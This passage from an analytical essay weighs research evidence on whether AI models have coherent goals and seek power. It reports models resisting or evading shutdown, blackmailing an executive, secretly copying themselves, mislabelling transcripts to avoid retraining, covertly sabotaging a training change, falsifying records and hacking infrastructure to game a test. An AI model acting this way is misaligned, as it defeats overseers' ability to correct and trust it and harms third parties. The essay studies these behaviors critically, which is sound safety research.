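The LessWrong post also disputes how the original abstract described the results for model size. It says that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. For example, errors in the Gemma 3 family became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group. The post accepts that the researchers could have honestly reported that longer tasks were linked to less consistent errors.

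Another critic doubts that comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. On some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers even if long reasoning did not itself make models less consistent. Researchers could test this by making a model reason for longer on randomly chosen attempts. They did something close to this when they raised the reasoning budget, and errors became slightly more consistent, which suggests that length alone doesn't cause the inconsistency.

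Error incoherence also combines different kinds of failure. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer database during a long task. It may have read an instruction to leave the database alone and lost track of it hours later. It may never have checked whether the database was in use. Or it may have known everything relevant and gone ahead anyway because it cared too little about the harm. Any of these failures would add to the variance if it happened in some runs but not others. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to check first. If it still deleted the database, its values would be a more likely cause.

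In a reply to the LessWrong post, the researchers accepted part of the criticism. They said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what it implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" in the paper. In the revised blog post, they call the relationship between error incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the link with longer tasks as the most robust finding.

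That finding is compatible with METR's evidence that models can complete longer and longer tasks. A newer model may complete a week-long project that its predecessor couldn't, while the errors it still makes on such projects are mostly random. Error incoherence doesn't measure how often a model carries a harmful plan through to the end, which is needed to assess the risk of power-seeking.

### Choices that fit one ranking

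A different kind of study suggests that larger models are more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two states it would prefer, then looked for one set of utilities that would explain all its choices.

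Because a model may choose differently when asked again, they gave each outcome an average utility and some random variation. If *x* and *y* have average utilities μ<sub>x</sub> and μ<sub>y</sub> and variances σ<sub>x</sub>² and σ<sub>y</sub>², the model should choose *x* with probability

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two outcomes have the same average utility, this gives 50%. When the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it gives 84%.

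These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences, like those in the pizza example, were also rarer in larger models. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a circle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. The values that larger models put on gambles were also closer to the average value of the possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

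Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In another test, larger models valued some situations according to how likely those situations were to lead to a good result, which suggests that the models valued them as means to an end.

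Larger models, which had more coherent preferences, generally disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions. They moderately liked other kinds of power, about as much as smaller models did. This is some evidence that preferences can become more coherent without coming to favour coercive power. However, it covers only stated preferences, and developers train models to give acceptable answers about power.

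One result fits poorly with the idea of growing coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve, like the one in Ainslie's theory of human impatience, matched GPT-4o's answers well, and it generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers emphasise that such models give considerable weight to the distant future. But a model that kept using this curve would reverse its preferences as the rewards came nearer, as people do in Ainslie's theory.

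### How far the preferences depend on the question

The order of two options can affect which one a model picks, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This is sensible for finding an underlying preference, but it can hide inconsistency. If a model always picks the first option, the combined result is 50% for each, which looks like indifference.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows how much wording can affect a model's answers. It repeats an experiment which suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models make more utilitarian moral judgments than GPT-4o, meaning that they more often choose whatever produces the best total result. The paper tests four models with four versions of each question. When it rewords a well-known dilemma about a runaway trolley to fix problems in the original, GPT-4o gives the utilitarian answer 99–100%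 of the time, as the reasoning models do. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model prefers. But the better wording made the models look more alike, so sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that they have no stable preference.

Asking models for numbers tests their consistency more strictly than asking them to choose. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. For example, if a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for a bicycle and $200 for a tent, it should also estimate that she would pay $100 to exchange the tent for the bicycle. An estimate of $40 would be inconsistent with the other two. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' judgments. The result resembles Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding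 that the prices people give contradict their choices, but the models were estimating other people's preferences, so their own preferences could still be consistent.

### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A consistent ranking matters to the power-seeking argument only if it affects what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the basic *Utility Engineering* result with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held out for testing.

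The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Other language models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake. If the models' preferences motivated them, they should have written better when the prize was something they had ranked high.

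| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize against less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prize made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote. They could have written better, since an appeal for effort improved their work. Some prizes did affect them, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose those harmful prizes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them.

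This is the strongest evidence here against treating a model's stated ranking as a set of goals it pursues. But a model might doubt that an essay could save lives, or writing quality might be a poor measure of motivation. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted what they advised about donations and which requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences may therefore affect which action a model chooses without making it try harder at a task someone else has set. It would be more worrying if an agent gave up some success on a real task for an outcome it had ranked highly.

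### Repeated answers, different choices and separate copies

A model could fit the descriptions in both *The Hot Mess of AI* and *Utility Engineering*, although the two papers seem to disagree. Suppose it chooses X over Y 70% of the time, Y over Z 70% of the time, and X over Z 85% of the time. One set of utilities fits these choices almost perfectly. But if X is the correct answer in the first comparison, 70% of the model's error on that comparison is variance. *Utility Engineering* looks for a consistent pattern across choices and allows for noise within each one, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures error incoherence, the share of error that comes from that noise.

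The studies therefore bear on different parts of the picture of a unified planner.

| Measure | Property it bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by people (2023) | Coherent preferences | Raters disagreed about what coherence means |
| Error incoherence | None directly, but it affects how reliably a system could complete a plan | Needs a task with a known right answer |
| Choices between pairs of outcomes | Coherent preferences | Records what models say |
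| Effort for preferred prizes | Whether coherent preferences guide behavior | Covers only the quality of short pieces of writing |
| Attitudes to a change of values | Goal stability | A model may object to a change without resisting it |

For the last of these measures, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models rated such futures lower when the original preference was stronger, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. The researchers say this result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

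None of these studies measures a long planning horizon. The questions about money come closest, but a model can answer that it would wait five years for a larger sum without making a plan that lasts five years. The studies also don't test persistence, since nearly all of them use separate short runs.

They also do not measure unity across copies. A thousand copies that all rank "You receive a pet parrot" highly would still compete for a single parrot if their goals were indexical, meaning that each copy took "you" to mean itself. To test whether their goals are indexical, researchers would have to give the copies a chance to help or obstruct one another, and see whether a copy would give up its own parrot so that another could have two.

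## What trained agents do when power is useful

Researchers who study consistency mostly ask models what they prefer. Another approach is to put a model in a situation where some form of power, such as staying switched on, would help it, and watch what it does. Since 2025, researchers have seen models blackmail people, disable shutdown scripts and falsify records in such situations. Few people dispute these findings, but there are at least four explanations for the behavior, and each predicts that a different change would stop it.

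| Explanation | Why the model acts | What should change the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | The act serves a goal the model has | Making the act useless for that goal |
| Enacted persona | A character in this situation would do it | Changing the role or the story |
| Ambiguous instructions | The model thinks its instructions allow or require it | Stating plainly what it must not do |
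| Learned habit | Training rewarded similar acts | Training without those rewards |

More than one can be true. A character can reason about means and ends, and training can reward the habit of doing so.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model read company emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary, which reported that models from every provider showed some willingness to do such things. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not to confusion or error.

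Blackmail was a means of avoiding shutdown, so the result fits means-end reasoning. It also fits the persona account, because blackmail is a predictable turn in a story where a threatened assistant learns a compromising secret, and a model that learned from human fiction might continue the story that way. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could keep the secret and the threat but make blackmail pointless, for example by telling the model that the executive no longer has any say over the shutdown. A model reasoning about means should then not blackmail him, while one continuing a familiar story might still do so.

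Anthropic has since reported much less misbehavior in these scenarios, but low rates are hard to interpret. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose to about 7%, so some of its good behavior seems to have depended on recognizing the test.

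### Shutdown and the wording of the instructions

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran shutdown experiments in a much simpler situation. A model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that they counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

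Staying on helped the model finish the questions, so its resistance could have come from means-end reasoning over only a few minutes. But its instructions also conflicted, since it had a task to finish and a warning that it would be shut down first. When researchers at Google DeepMind rewrote the instructions to say clearly that accepting shutdown took priority over the task, the Gemini model they tested stopped interfering with shutdown.

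This result counts against a survival instinct, which would give a model a reason to resist regardless of its instructions, but not against means-end reasoning in general. If a model's goal is to do what it has been asked, disabling the script may serve that goal under the vague instructions and defeat it under the clear ones.

Palisade found that some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it, so ambiguous instructions don't explain every case. Training that rewards finished tasks could have taught them to remove whatever gets in the way. Researchers could test this explanation by scheduling the shutdown for after the last question. If a model still disabled the shutdown script, neither an unfinished task nor conflicting instructions could be the reason.

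*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three increasingly strong claims that people draw from such experiments: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will probably do so unless people intervene substantially, and that some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper questions whether the evidence supports the last claim, and suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This doubt seems justified, because a model that won't stop partway through a quiz provides some support for a small-scale pursuit claim but hasn't had to weigh its task against anything important.

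Lynch and colleagues clearly told Gemini 3.1 Pro, running as an autonomous agent, to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wrap up its work, the model copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove the copy, it removed the visible one and made a secret one, writing that it would "be proactive about my own continuity". Its only remaining job was to close things down, so surviving wouldn't have helped it complete its task. That makes the persona explanation more plausible here, since the model seems to have been playing an AI that wants to live. But this was a single transcript from a search for failures.

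### Changing what a label leads to

In the most informative experiment in the summer 2026 study, models graded 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments designed to distress AI models, and others involved political surveillance. The graders had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

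Lynch and colleagues then varied one sentence about how the label would be used. In one version, the developer would use transcripts with the correct label to train future models *not* to refuse, and in another, it would use those with the false label. A third version mentioned no consequence. Each model did the grading 90 times under each version.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 85.6% of the time when the correct one would weaken refusals. The rate fell to 27.8% when no consequence was stated and to 16.7% when the false label would weaken refusals. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence reduced false labels from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same throughout, so the models' choices depended partly on the label's stated consequences. This is much better evidence of means-end reasoning than a model's own account of its reasons.

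Ambiguity about what counted as compliance made the false labels easier to give. Some graders argued that Claude had "complied" with Anthropic's rules by refusing its operator. A stricter definition reduced Mythos Preview's false labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, and in most of the remaining cases it gave no usable label, usually because it refused to. But when graders had the looser definition and could formally decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still gave the false label 16.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 26.7% of the time.

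The persona account may explain where the goal came from, because the graders were protecting refusals that fit the character Anthropic trains Claude to have. Models from other developers gave far fewer false labels, with GPT-5.5 at 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.1%. However, Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, so other models might mislabel just as readily to defend other values.

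Influence over how a company trains its future models is a kind of power, and Bostrom lists protecting one's values from change as an instrumental goal. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the correct label as a threat to future versions of itself. Elsewhere, it objected only to making an AI less willing to refuse harmful requests. In both cases, it used the influence it already had as a grader and didn't try to gain more.

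### Sabotage in one run, obedience in another

In another of the summer simulations, an AI company wanted to make a change to a model that would remove some of its ability to report on itself. Twelve models played the research agent running the job. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one other model hid an intervention, and only once. Several others often blocked or changed the job without permission but told the team.

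In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Gemini reasons that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would just restart it, so it should act subtly. That looks like means-end reasoning, but the scenario had also given Gemini a part to play. According to its instructions, it had worked on the project for two months, and in old messages it had objected to the change and the project leader had overruled it. Researchers could test whether this history supplied the motive by giving Gemini the same job and opportunity without it and seeing whether the sabotage disappeared.

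GPT-5.5 behaved in opposite ways in a simulated fraud. The founder of a failing startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted help hiding it from investors. The model altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it passed information from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. It had found stronger evidence of fraud in that run, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the results fit a bundle of dispositions better than one stable goal.

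These numbers don't show how often models would behave this way in real work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and often adjusted them to particular models. Such a search can show that a model will do something under some conditions, but it can't show that a model with no failures is safe, because another scenario might have produced some. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference about as often in those runs as in the others, but the groups are too small to show whether suspecting a test affected this.

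### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s, several researchers tried to teach human language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan, some people thought she had invented a name for it. Sceptics replied that she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the ape research with research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They wrote the paper at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They say that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

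Anthropic's account of its 2025 simulations is open to this criticism because it compares the models to a trusted employee who turns against the company. The comparison is useful for deciding how much access to give an AI, but it makes it easy for readers to imagine an employee's resentment or fear. Quoting a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model that learned from human writing will describe its actions in human terms whatever caused them. Lynch and colleagues say they treat such reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

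The criticism applies much less to the labelling experiment, which had a comparison group, a correct answer and a prediction that could have failed. Its conclusion requires only that graders respond to consequences, which the experiment measured, not that they feel loyalty to other models.

### Whether reward training increases the tendency

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares language models trained by reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers. The researchers suspected that the first kind would pursue instrumental goals more often, and they built a set of test situations to check. In some of their early experiments, a model with the task of making money tried to copy itself.

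More copies might earn more money, so this could be means-end reasoning. The model could also have been imitating the many stories in which an AI copies itself. A version of the task in which copies would be useless, such as negotiating a single sale, would help distinguish these explanations. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning is responsible, because finished models also differ in size, training data and much else. A better test would follow one model through its training and check whether the behavior became more common. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in 2026, after its agents attacked another company.

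### Agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity task. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and many of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service.

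Most of what is publicly known about the agents' reasoning comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

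METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scoring system would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained a code improperly. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about the scoring. But the scoring system made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting those codes.

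OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks, but the two accounts overlap. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined at the busiest time. The classifying agents found an interest in the scoring system in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When they had to choose one main motive, they chose the scoring system for about 60% of the attackers and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

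### One agent, many or neither

Some of the evidence makes the 1,200 agents look like a single agent. Nearly all ran the same model. They often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. Agents running out of their allotted computation sometimes passed their notes to another agent, so one project continued after the agent that started it had nearly run out.

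Many of the agents also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others, which is some evidence that copies care about a shared result rather than just their own success. One deliberated over giving up a large remaining budget for the group, and agreed after others urged it to. But many of the volunteers had little time left or thought they had already ruined their chances, so they often sacrificed little. An agent that gave up a task it expected to pass would be better evidence that its goal wasn't indexical.

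Other evidence fits a group of separate agents. They had to recruit and sometimes pressure one another, which a unified planner would not need to do with its own parts. They overwrote each other's work and complained about it. One accidentally impersonated another, and some then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least one decided the attack was malicious and stayed out. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds.

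The agents are probably best described as separate members of a rough organisation they formed. They divided up the work, appointed owners for projects and developed rules for stopping one another. Like people in an organisation, they could act together without being a unified agent. They may have been easier to coordinate than people, because the same training had given them similar aims and habits. But a shared aim of passing the test was enough for them to coordinate, and the reports give no sign that they had a common plan before they met.

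### Whether the agents were seeking power

The incident is a real example of the pursuit claim on a modest scale. Agents with different tasks pursued the same intermediate aims, including internet access, passwords and control of shared computers. METR's classifiers found a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 of the 100 attackers. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. Because power is useful for many purposes, we would expect agents to behave this way.

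The agents seem to have pursued these aims as means rather than ends. One of the main organisers hoped to alter its target through Hugging Face's systems, and it seemed to lose interest once that looked unlikely. The reports contain no evidence that the agents planned to disempower people or had a goal that reached far beyond the test. METR found that agents thought a great deal about deceiving automated checks but rarely about deceiving humans. So the incident provides little direct support for the catastrophic pursuit claim, although it shows that agents can do serious damage while pursuing a goal as small as a passing grade.

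Ambiguous instructions explain little of this. The instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in their target, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But they may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. In a search of roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

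The evidence for a learned habit is stronger. OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the research model. Agents also probed off-limits systems more often over one of these runs, and training rewarded some of this probing. For example, an agent that had to reproduce a hidden piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI thinks agents' use of improvised message boards grew out of training in which they were supposed to work together.

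A habit of this kind is compatible with means-end reasoning. Training seems to have strengthened the agents' readiness to look for any route to a passing score, and they applied it to systems they had never seen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They seem to have pursued the score itself rather than honestly demonstrating the skill it was supposed to measure.

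The tendency also depended heavily on context. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A fixed goal of gaining access would probably not have weakened so much. The instructions and software may have clarified what was allowed, given the models a different character to play, or limited what they could do, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show which of these mattered.

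Nobody scripted the message board or the attack, which makes the incident better evidence in one respect than a staged simulation, where researchers may have written the plot themselves. But OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed or how often such a combination will recur. An investigator who worked on METR's report calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It may well be one, but METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Its three investigators had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

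According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. Researchers could go further by repeating the test with versions of the model from before and after those runs, and truthfully telling some of the agents that the scoring system checked only the code. If the informed agents submitted their codes and left Hugging Face alone, that would support METR's account of their motive. If they attacked anyway, the explanation would have to be a habit, a role or some other goal. For now, outside researchers can't run this experiment on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it.
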